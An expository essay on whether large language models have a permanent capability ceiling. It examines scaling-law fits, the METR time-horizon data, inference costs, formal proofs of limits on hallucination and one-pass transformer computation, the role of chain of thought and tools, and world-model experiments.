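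The singularity hypothesis does not logically require LLMs. It requires at least one method, or a succession of methods, to keep yielding returns long enough for AI to far surpass human level. A proof that LLMs cannot provide such returns would rule out one candidate. However, because the argument for the hypothesis is not specific to any technology, it does not show that any particular one will work.

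## What a permanent capability ceiling would be

A permanent ceiling is a level of capability that a class of systems can never pass. Flattening graphs and the rising cost of each new gain don't show that LLMs, or AI in general, have such a ceiling, though people who predict one often cite them. A graph covers only a few years, and prices can fall. Predicting a permanent ceiling therefore requires a more exact claim and a different kind of support.

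### Four things to state

Anyone who claims that there is a ceiling has to say:

- which class of systems cannot pass it;
- which capability it limits, and at what level;
- what resources the systems may use, such as computation, data, money and time per problem;
- how long the limit lasts. A permanent ceiling must also bind systems of the same class that nobody has built yet.

In symbols, let *K*(*s*, *r*) be the capability of system *s* when it has resources *r*. A class of systems has a ceiling *c* if

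*K*(*s*, *r*) ≤ *c*

for every system *s* in the class that anyone could build during the stated period, and for every *r* that the claim allows. If the ceiling is permanent, the period has no end.

A true claim about a permanent ceiling can become false if one part of it changes, such as the class of systems it covers. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, will never do a day's work as a software engineer, which is a permanent ceiling for that model. The same claim about all LLMs would be false, because later ones have done such work.

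For tasks with checkable answers, such as proving theorems, a useful claim about a permanent ceiling has to allow as much computation as people could ever obtain, but not an infinite amount. An LLM gives every possible token a probability above zero, so if someone sampled from it forever, it would eventually write every text short enough to fit in its output. Those texts would include every proof of that length, and a proof checker could pick them out. With unlimited resources, even a poor model would therefore have no interesting ceiling in mathematics.

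One of the few ceilings that researchers have specified almost completely comes from reward training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems that they had held back. They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*b*)

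Here *R* is the success rate, *C* is the computation used for reward training, and *R*₀ is the success rate at the start. *C*mid is the computation that produces half of the total gain, and *b* sets how steep the curve is. As *C* grows without limit, *R* approaches *R*max, the ceiling for one model, one training recipe and one set of data.

In one experiment, *R*max rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, so 0.52 was a ceiling only for models trained with the less precise arithmetic. Even calling it a ceiling for those models depends on the choice of curve. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a formula with no plateau fits the usual range of such data about as well as the S-curve, because the flat part appears only late in training.

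### What people mistake for a ceiling

| Observation | What has happened | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A measured capability has stopped rising for a time | A new method, or more of some scarce input |
| Slowdown | The capability rises by less each year than before | Faster research or investment |
| Diminishing returns | Each extra unit of input adds less than the last | A more efficient method; gains may continue without one |
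| Saturated benchmark | Systems score close to the highest mark the test allows | A harder test |
| Prohibitive cost | A system could do the task, but nobody will pay for it | Cheaper computation |
| Permanent ceiling | No system in the class can ever pass the level | Nothing, except a system outside the class |

The best-known graph of AI progress shows how easily people can confuse these. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for each model. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a human professional two hours. Horizons grew exponentially for years.

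*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The paper noted that data alone could not rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at its steepest point. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so the curve would have levelled off at a few hours.

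A month after the paper appeared, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so even the lower bound is well above a few hours.

After that, METR ran short of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so it could barely measure how much better a later model was than Mythos. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recounts that METR's graph ended with Mythos in May 2026. It ended because the test was saturated, which is no evidence that the models had stopped improving. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, although longer tasks do get harder. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,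 even though both are tenfold increases, so a model's horizon can rise quickly or slowly because of the units used to measure it.

Parts of a technology can also plateau while the whole keeps improving. Ge and colleagues treat an LLM's capability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last one flattens. They cautiously conclude that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop. By the same reasoning, a plateau in pretraining alone would not mean that AI had stopped improving.

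### The scaling law of 2022

The most famous formula in the debate does contain a constant that looks like a ceiling. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 language models and fitted this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

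*L* is the loss, the average logarithmic prediction error that pretraining reduces. *N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, but *E* does not change.

To test their conclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the formula's prediction for a model of that size and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

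| Part of the loss | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Constant *E* | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| Model-size term | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Data term | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Total | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the larger model needs about a hundred times as much. The part of the loss above *E* falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124, and another hundredfold increase in computation would halve it again. Returns diminish steeply, but the loss never stops falling.

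The constants later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded its constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The new fit was

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

which gives about 1.974 for the smaller model and 1.886 for the larger one. The practical advice of 2022, to increase model size and data in equal proportion, survived the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed this, and also confirmed that the original team had greatly overstated its precision.

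The correction matters more for anyone who treats *E* as a limit that no model can pass. The old formula predicts a loss of 1.814 for the larger model, which is slightly below the new constant of 1.817. Under the new fit, a model of any size would be unable to reach that loss.

More careful fitting does not fully solve the problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run. Estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between curves that fit the data equally well.

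### Why the constant does not limit ability

Even if researchers knew *E* exactly, it would still measure how unpredictable text is. The best possible predictor of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A superintelligence could do no better, but that would not show a limit on its intelligence. Text contains many similar surprises, such as a stranger's name or which of two synonyms an author chose. Hoffmann and colleagues identify *E* with the "entropy of natural text", the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor.

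The floor also changes with the data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same kind of network, a transformer, to predict images of different sizes piece by piece. The fitted floor was 3.12 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 2.64 for 16 by 16 and 2.20 for 32 by 32. *E* doesn't apply to reward training, because the goal there is no longer to match human text.

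Near the floor, a small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The 2022 formula gives it a loss of about 1.993, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla, trained with the same amount of computation, scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, beating Gopher by more than seven points. Similarly, when Henighan and colleagues retrained their image predictors to recognise objects, larger models kept getting better at it even after the prediction loss had almost levelled off.

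### Why a smooth curve does not promise ability

Enthusiasts can misuse the same formula to predict that every ability will arrive reliably. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes loss as falling "smoothly, monotonically, and predictably" with computation, data and parameters, but loss is an average over all tokens, and a rare skill hardly affects it.

Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, such as spotting the decisive step in a proof. Learning the skill raises the probability a model gives the right token from 1% to 90%, which cuts the error on that token from about 4.6 to about 0.1. This lowers the average loss by only 0.000045, while the hundredfold increase in the table lowers it by 0.12. The loss could therefore follow the formula whether or not the model ever learned the skill.

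Henighan and colleagues found a gap of this kind in an early experiment. They trained transformers on computer-generated mathematics problems and then gave them harder ones. Larger models did better overall, but among models that did equally well on the training type of problem, the larger ones had no advantage on the harder type. This shows that increasing a model's size can improve its loss without adding any special ability to go beyond the training data. The models were small by today's standards, and the result does not show that modern LLMs cannot generalise.

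### Paying more for each gain

Since late 2024 developers have relied heavily on test-time compute, and there is strong evidence that its returns diminish. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, with a graph showing its accuracy in a mathematics contest rising in a straight line as it used more computation. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the horizontal axis was logarithmic. Each step to the right multiplied the computation, so equal gains in accuracy needed exponentially more of it. Running a model many times and keeping the best answer produces a similar line, so the graph could not show how much o1 improved on this brute-force method.

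According to Ord, running the most expensive version of o3 on a visual puzzle cost about $3,000, while an untrained person would solve it for $3. He later wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that all kinds of scaling bring steady gains, but only by exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot go on growing forever.

Epoch AI accepts much of this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) but doubts that the costs will last. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, as developers train smaller models to match larger ones and chips become cheaper. It also cites Ord's estimate that a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised o1's contest score from about 20% to about 80%. If both estimates hold, after two or three years the 80% result would cost what the 20% result did at first. Steady progress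 on a fixed budget could then continue as long as prices kept falling.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also asked whether agents were becoming too expensive to use. He divided the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the time a person would need for it. At its cheapest, Grok 4 cost 40 cents per hour of human work, but this rose to about $13 by the point where extra spending had almost stopped helping. At its full horizon, o3 cost $350 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The figures for the models are probably too high because Ord used the maximum budget for each task, which a successful run need not spend. He also warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates. His distinction between what AI can do in principle and what people will pay for still holds, and the first may far exceed the second.

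### Telling a high price from a ceiling

The graph that Ord used shows real plateaus. Each model's horizon eventually stops rising, however much is spent on a task, while the human line keeps rising because people can do longer tasks when they have more time. Since people can pass the level where the models flatten, the test can measure longer horizons than the models reach. These plateaus look more like ceilings than high prices do, because spending more would not help. But each plateau applies to one model with one set of tools, and later models have flattened at higher levels.

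To learn whether a plateau applies to a whole class of systems, researchers have to vary the systems within that class. In his Forethought essay, Ord says that a method which levelled off at 80% on a test where earlier ones had levelled off at 40% would be a substantial advance. It would also prove that 40% had never been a ceiling for the class. It would be evidence for a ceiling if LLMs of many sizes, trained on different data with different rewards, all levelled off at the same score on a task that people could do, and a hundred times the computation didn't raise any of their scores. A shortage of data or chips could also stop every laboratory at once, so the training runs compared would need enough of both.

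Even then, the evidence would cover only the systems people had tried. To conclude that every future system in the class would fail too, a critic would need a reason why all of them must fail, such as an impossibility theorem or an account of something they all lack.

### Byrnes and the chess engine

A system can also improve forever and still have a ceiling, which is why Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". In a June 2026 note, he wrote that chess engines show no sign of a plateau. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), but no chess engine is going to take over the world. He thinks LLMs may likewise keep improving and still always lack something needed to transform the world.

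The engine's 50% score on his mixed test of chess puzzles and sports trivia is a true permanent ceiling. The class is chess engines, and the capability is the score on the mixed test. More computation or time would not raise that score, because a chess engine has no way to answer a question about sports. This ceiling can be found without fitting a curve, and a graph of the engine's chess rating would not show it.

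How much a missing ability matters depends on the task. On the mixed test, a system that lacks one ability loses half the marks. But if a job has ten steps and a system can never do one of them, it will never finish the job alone, however well it does the other nine. Someone could also combine the system with a tool that supplies the missing ability. Stockfish joined to a sports database would score close to 100% on the mixed test, though chess engines alone would still have the same ceiling.

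The two kinds of claim therefore need different evidence. Better results in mathematics or programming count against the claim that LLMs will stop improving. They count against the claim that LLMs will always lack a particular ability only if the results required that ability, so a critic who makes this claim has to name the ability in advance. Byrnes named one in the discussion after his note. He expects LLMs, including future models with much more reward training, always to be worse than people at the kind of research that invents a new AI paradigm. He has not published a full argument for this claim.

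## Proofs that language models have limits

Researchers have proved several limits on language models. Some hold for every computer, and probably for people too, so they give no reason to expect LLMs in particular to stop short of general intelligence. Others apply only to a fixed model that answers immediately, or to one that never corrects a mistake. People often read these as limits on today's AI systems, even though those systems write out long reasoning, run programs and check their results.

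### Errors that no computer can avoid

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no one can ever eliminate hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. Their first proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. Suppose someone lists every model in some class and every possible question, and each answer is yes or no:

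| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

The proof is a diagonal argument. It lists the models and defines the correct answer to question 1 as the opposite of model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as the opposite of model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once, however long the list is.

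The proof assumes only that a program could generate the list of models. But it sets the "correct" answers after the models have answered, so the questions need not be about anything. A program that is not on the list could therefore get every question right by running the models and reversing their answers.

Mohsin and colleagues extend the result to infinitely many errors per model. Their printed proof contains a slip. It chooses which model to contradict at question *k* by computing *k* mod (*k* + 1), which always equals *k*, so it contradicts each model only once. The proof works if the rule instead returns to every model infinitely often. Even so, infinitely many errors can be very rare. A model that erred only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make six mistakes in the first million. Majumdar (2026) similarly objects in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*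 that such proofs show that failures must occur but not how many to expect.

Another of their proofs concerns a real problem, deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program and input. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for everything else. The table and the model together would then solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

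This proof assumes that the model has to answer. A cautious system could run the program for an hour, report that the program stops if it does so in that time, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never say anything false. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably count such a reply as incompleteness, but it is not a hallucination.

Neither proof depends on transformers or on text. Mohsin and colleagues say their results hold for any architecture and training method, and that a second model cannot remove every error by checking the first. The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero and brain emulations, and also to mathematicians, unless human thought does something no algorithm can, as Penrose believes. People have general intelligence even though they cannot solve Turing's problem, so failing to solve it cannot rule out AGI.

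### Limited memory and four other claims

Mohsin and colleagues also prove that a finite model cannot store unlimited facts. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2^1,000 possible states, too few to record every possible set of answers to 1,001 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A model has to learn facts without a pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, one by one, and it may see each only a few times in training. Mohsin and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's statements were over 90% accurate for very well-known people but less than 40% accurate for people whose Wikipedia pages hardly anyone visits. People can't remember millions of birthdays either, but they can look them up, as can a model with a search tool.

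Hallucination is one of five limits that the paper describes as fundamental. The arguments for the other four depend more on particular model designs and on measurements, many of them from models of the GPT-4 generation or earlier.

| Claimed limit | Reason given | Remedies the paper discusses |
|---|---|---|
| Context compression: models use long inputs poorly | Training text has few long-distance links, signals of position fade, and more words compete for attention | Training on longer texts, rescaled position signals, sparse attention |
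| Reasoning degradation | Predicting likely text does not reward valid reasoning | Logic solvers, running code, checking claims |
| Retrieval fragility: documents that a model looks up can mislead it | Only some relevant documents fit in the input, and attackers can plant false ones | Better selection of passages, detectors for planted documents |
| Multimodal misalignment: text outweighs images | Developers often attach a vision module to a finished text model | Rewards for using images, data from robots, explicit descriptions of scenes |

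The mathematics of context compression shows that such a limit can be mild. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in the input, in proportion to the exponential of each token's score. For one relevant token to keep half the total against *N* irrelevant ones, its score must exceed theirs by about ln *N*. This lead is about 6.9 for a thousand irrelevant tokens and 13.8 for a million, so it only doubles when the input becomes a thousand times longer. The proof that attention to the relevant token shrinks toward zero as the input grows assumes that the lead stays fixed.

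Most remedies for poor reasoning give part of the work to another program. In one example, a model wrote code for grade-school mathematics problems and a Python interpreter ran it. The model scored about 72% this way, up from 55–65% when it did the arithmetic in its own written reasoning. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not fix reasoning, but an LLM could still reason well with a solver attached.

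### What the prompt leaves out

Majumdar derives a limit that depends on the task. Let *X* be the prompt and *Y* the output that the user wants. The "reliability ceiling" is

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes.

Suppose an assistant has to predict which of eight equally likely book covers a client will choose. The uncertainty is three bits, because halving eight options three times leaves one. The prompt rules out four covers, which removes one bit, so *R*\* is 1/3. The client's style guide would rule out two more, but the assistant has not seen it. The choice between the last two depends on the client's mood. Majumdar calls the missing style guide a resolvable gap and the mood a subjective gap, and each accounts for another third of the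 uncertainty.

The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a message cannot add information about something the message does not reveal. The proof assumes that the model sees only the prompt. Under that assumption, the ceiling applies to models of any architecture and size, and to a person given the same prompt. Retrieval and tools raise the ceiling by bringing in new information. If the assistant can read the style guide, *R*\* rises to 2/3 and the assistant's chance of picking the right cover rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

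*R*\* is not a success rate. If the right answer is "yes" 99% of the time whatever the prompt, the prompt removes no uncertainty, so *R*\* is zero. A model that always answers "yes" would still be right 99% of the time.

For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, *R*\* is 1, so the ceiling rules nothing out. Majumdar's comparison of the best scores on public benchmarks fits this. Where the leading models had reached similar scores on mathematics tests with exact checking, those scores were nearly perfect, while on most writing tests they had reached similar scores well below the maximum. The ceiling is therefore least of an obstacle in programming and mathematics, two of the abilities that matter most for AI that improves AI. AI research also depends on the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, but running them supplies those results.

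### Mistakes that pile up in long answers

A mistake in a model's answer becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Majumdar considers an output of *L* tokens in which each step has at least a probability *ε* of going fatally wrong. The chance *F* that the whole output is acceptable then satisfies

*F* ≤ *e*^(−*εL*)

If a model makes one fatal error per thousand tokens on average, a 1,000-token answer succeeds at most 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than once in 20,000 attempts.

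Early models did fail in roughly this way. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests of Codex, an OpenAI coding model from 2021, in which each extra operation in a chain cut the success rate by a factor of two to three.

Majumdar's proof assumes that later tokens never undo an error. A reasoning model that goes back and corrects a mistake breaks that assumption, and so does a programmer who fixes a bug. Majumdar proves that adding a checker to find and correct mistakes along the way slows the decline.

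The effect can be very large. Suppose a perfect checker inspects the 10,000-token answer every 100 tokens, discards any faulty block and lets the model try again, up to five times. Each attempt at a block succeeds about 90% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of finishing all 100 blocks is about 99.9%, and the model writes only about 10% more text. In practice the gains are smaller, because checkers miss some errors and a model may repeat the same mistake. But AI systems have translated a program of half a million lines, which they could hardly have done if every error had been permanent.

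Checking works best when errors show up close to where they occur, as type errors in code do. Majumdar argues that checking helps little with a poem, because the quality of one line depends on lines not yet written. The same would be true for any writer, human or machine, who could never revise.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

The most specific results about transformers concern how many steps of computation they can do in a row. Information moves through a transformer layer by layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so a longer input adds more computation in parallel but doesn't add more steps in a row.

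Computer scientists compare transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates can compute AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which tests whether most of the inputs are 1. A transformer that answers in a single pass, with a fixed number of layers and realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that this class still includes multiplication, division and sorting.

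Keeping track of swaps is probably outside it. Take five cups in a row and swap two at a time:

| Places swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 3 | A C B D E |
| 4 and 5 | A C B E D |
| 2 and 4 | A E B C D |

The order of the swaps matters. If the first two had been made in the opposite order, the cups would have stood at C A B D E instead of B C A D E. By contrast, the state of a light switch depends only on how many times people have pressed it, so a shallow circuit can work it out by counting the presses.

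A machine can shorten the work by combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement while it combines the next two into another, and so on, then combining the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the input, so any fixed number of layers is eventually too few. Nobody has ruled out a better shortcut, so the limit depends on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which most experts believe. NC¹ is a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

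The theorem also concerns inputs of unlimited length. If each round took four layers, a network of 100 layers could in principle combine more than 33 million swaps in one pass. In practice, trained models fail much sooner. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, on problems of this kind with 8 to 128 items. Models that had to answer at once did well on short inputs and collapsed on longer ones, and adding layers only moved the collapse to longer inputs.

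Any network with a fixed number of layers has the same limit when it answers in one pass, whether it plays Go or predicts video. People also have to follow a long series of swaps one at a time.

### What changes when the model writes its steps

If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, it can work out each new order in one pass from the last line it wrote and the next swap. The models that He and colleagues trained to write such steps solved problems of every length tested. When the researchers erased the steps before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance.

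How much a transformer gains depends on how many steps it can write for an input of length *n*:

| Written steps | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, the problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Tracking swaps, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in such a number of steps |
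| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) established the results for log *n* and *n* steps, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the same line of work with the result for P. The last row comes from a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A related proof in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows why the number of steps matters. With *T* written steps, a transformer can imitate any circuit of *T* gates, because each step can record the output of one gate.

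Many short attempts cannot always replace a single long one. Running a model a fixed number of times and combining the answers still amounts to a shallow circuit, as He and colleagues prove. For some problems about connections in a graph, *Let Me Think!* (2025) finds that one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones.

He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, probably because the models could still read the answer, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. These models had learned to reason before answering, so the drop may overstate how badly a model trained to answer immediately would do.

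This seems to conflict with Mohsin and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning is often disposable because changing it hardly affects the answer. The two views can both be right, but about different tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes a review of more than 100 papers and new tests of 14 models, in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. It did little for questions of common sense or factual knowledge, and sometimes made answers worse. If a model can answer a question in one pass, erasing the written steps does not make its answer worse.

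The table describes what a model could do with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns about its own results. Some later work has begun to address this problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that, on a task that involves following links in a graph, rewarding only the final answer can teach a transformer to write useful steps, but only with the right training data. Long reasoning can also go wrong in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates a depth beyond which written reasoning becomes unreliable and a model should use a tool instead.

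### A flat line in older models

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured a ceiling rather than proving one. He tested two families of openly available models, OPT and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 250 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU exam, 250 arithmetic problems and 250 questions about whether two sentences meant the same thing. The changes in loss below are for OPT, whose largest tested model is 240 times the size of its smallest.

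| Task | Accuracy from smallest to largest | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | 19–20% throughout | −31% |
| Arithmetic | 2.4% to 31% | −27% |
| Same meaning or not | About 60% throughout | −16% |

The mathematics questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Marín infers from the models' scores of 19–20% that they had learned a bias towards wrong answers. But with only 250 questions, those scores are at the edge of what guessing would produce. A model of any size could also score this badly if it ignored the questions and favoured one letter.

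The paper's MMLU scores are also inconsistent. In a further experiment, Marín copied attention patterns between two OPT models, and their MMLU scores collapsed. But before the change, the models scored 50% and 44%, more than twice the headline figure, and Marín does not explain the difference. All the MMLU scores in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so it may have used as few as 16 questions. Marín concedes that the collapse might only mean that models of different sizes are incompatible.

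The finding that loss can fall without any gain in accuracy probably applies to newer models too, because a rare skill hardly affects average loss. The flat accuracy in Marín's tests does not carry over to them. He ran the tests in January 2024 on models that were already old, without long reasoning or tools. Chinchilla, which also learned by predicting text, had done far better on MMLU as a whole in 2022. Marín describes the results as limits of "specific implementations, not paradigm failures".

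### What survives when the model has tools

A model with a Python interpreter can follow a million swaps by writing a short program. The theorem about one pass still applies to the model, but it doesn't limit what the model and interpreter can do together. A search engine supplies facts that the model never memorised, and a proof checker catches errors that would otherwise spread.

Some limits remain. Tools are programs too, so no combination of them can settle every case of Turing's problem. A system cannot report a fact that is missing from its weights and from every source it can consult, unless it can work it out or run an experiment. Some tasks consist of steps that depend on one another, so ten thousand agents working in parallel may be hardly faster than one. Problems that need exponentially many steps cannot be solved in practice for large inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues use such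 an argument against human-like machine learning in general, not only against LLMs. All of these limits apply to other computers as well.

In practice, the quality of the checking limits LLM systems most. The calculation with 100 blocks assumed a perfect checker. Compilers and proof checkers come close, but nothing similar exists for judging a business plan or choosing a research question. In such tasks, a model's errors can go unnoticed and accumulate. People have the same problem and partly overcome it by learning from how their decisions turn out.

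To show that LLMs in particular must fall short, a critic would have to prove that no practical amount of training on prediction and reward can produce weights that use written steps and tools well enough, and that some other method can. The proofs about transformers instead concern what a network can compute once it has its weights, and with enough written steps that includes everything a computer can do.

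## Whether language models lack something that scale cannot supply

The proofs about transformers do not settle whether training will ever find weights good enough for general intelligence. Critics who doubt it usually point to something LLMs lack: a grasp of the physical world, the ability to keep learning, quick adaptation to unfamiliar problems, or ideas that no person has had. Such an argument works only if general intelligence requires the missing ability and if more training, longer reasoning and better tools cannot supply it. Critics have good evidence that several of these gaps exist but much less evidence that they are permanent. The mathematics of autumn 2026 closed much of one of them.

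### A model of the physical world

LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, because nobody bothers to write it down. In support, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10^15 bytes in total. That is some fifty times the text that developers used to train the largest models of early 2024.

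The number of bytes reaching a child's senses is a poor measure of what the child learns, since each moment of vision is almost the same as the last. People blind from birth miss nearly all of those bytes, and their intelligence is as general as anyone else's. But blind children still touch, move and drop things, so their case does not show that text alone is enough for general intelligence.

Two experiments bear more directly on whether a text predictor can form a model of what its text describes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second, smaller network to predict the contents of each square from the first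 network's internal activity. The second network was wrong about 2% of the time, compared with 26% when it was trained on the activity of a network with random weights. The researchers also altered the first network's internal activity to flip a disc, and its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using the information it stored about the board to predict moves.

The other experiment was less favorable to LLMs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always chose a legal next turn, but the map the researchers reconstructed from those choices contained streets that do not exist, some passing over other streets. Forcing a detour at about 1% of turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

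The two studies conflict less than they seem to, although Transformer calls their evidence mixed. Vafa's team also tested Othello models, and one trained on randomly generated games passed while one trained on championship games did badly. In New York, a model trained on random wanderings handled detours far better than one trained on efficient routes, though its map was still incoherent. Experts' games and efficient routes rarely include unusual situations, so a model can predict them well without learning what happens in those situations. Developers can choose training data that covers more of them. The experiments used small models on single tasks, so they cannot settle what a frontier model knows about physics. They refute the claim that predicting the next token never produces a model of the world, and they show that nearly perfect predictions do not guarantee a good one.

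Physical skill is a separate matter. Transformer points out that LLMs have absorbed every book about driving and still cannot drive, but a system without a camera or a steering wheel would fail that test however well it understood cars. Physical skill also matters less for the singularity, since a model could lack it and still design its successor.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Enthusiasts often cite the essay in favour of LLMs, but Sutton himself regards LLMs as a dead end, partly because they rely so heavily on human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. The animal learns this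 throughout its life by acting, seeing the result and adjusting.

Reward training partly addresses this, because the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed. Genewein and colleagues think agents that generate their own data, in simulation and in the real world, may even let developers overcome a shortage of human text. But the model stops learning from its attempts when training ends.

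Critics often pair Sutton's complaint with another, that machines need far too much experience to learn. The Transformer article contrasts the 50 supervised hours that Florida requires of a learner driver with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving cars have covered, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have had over 130,000 times as much practice on real roads. But this comparison leaves out the sixteen years the learner has already spent learning to see, judge distances and predict what people will do. Waymo's system is also not an LLM. It learns from experience, as Sutton recommends, and still needs an enormous amount of it, so slow learning is hardly specific to language models.

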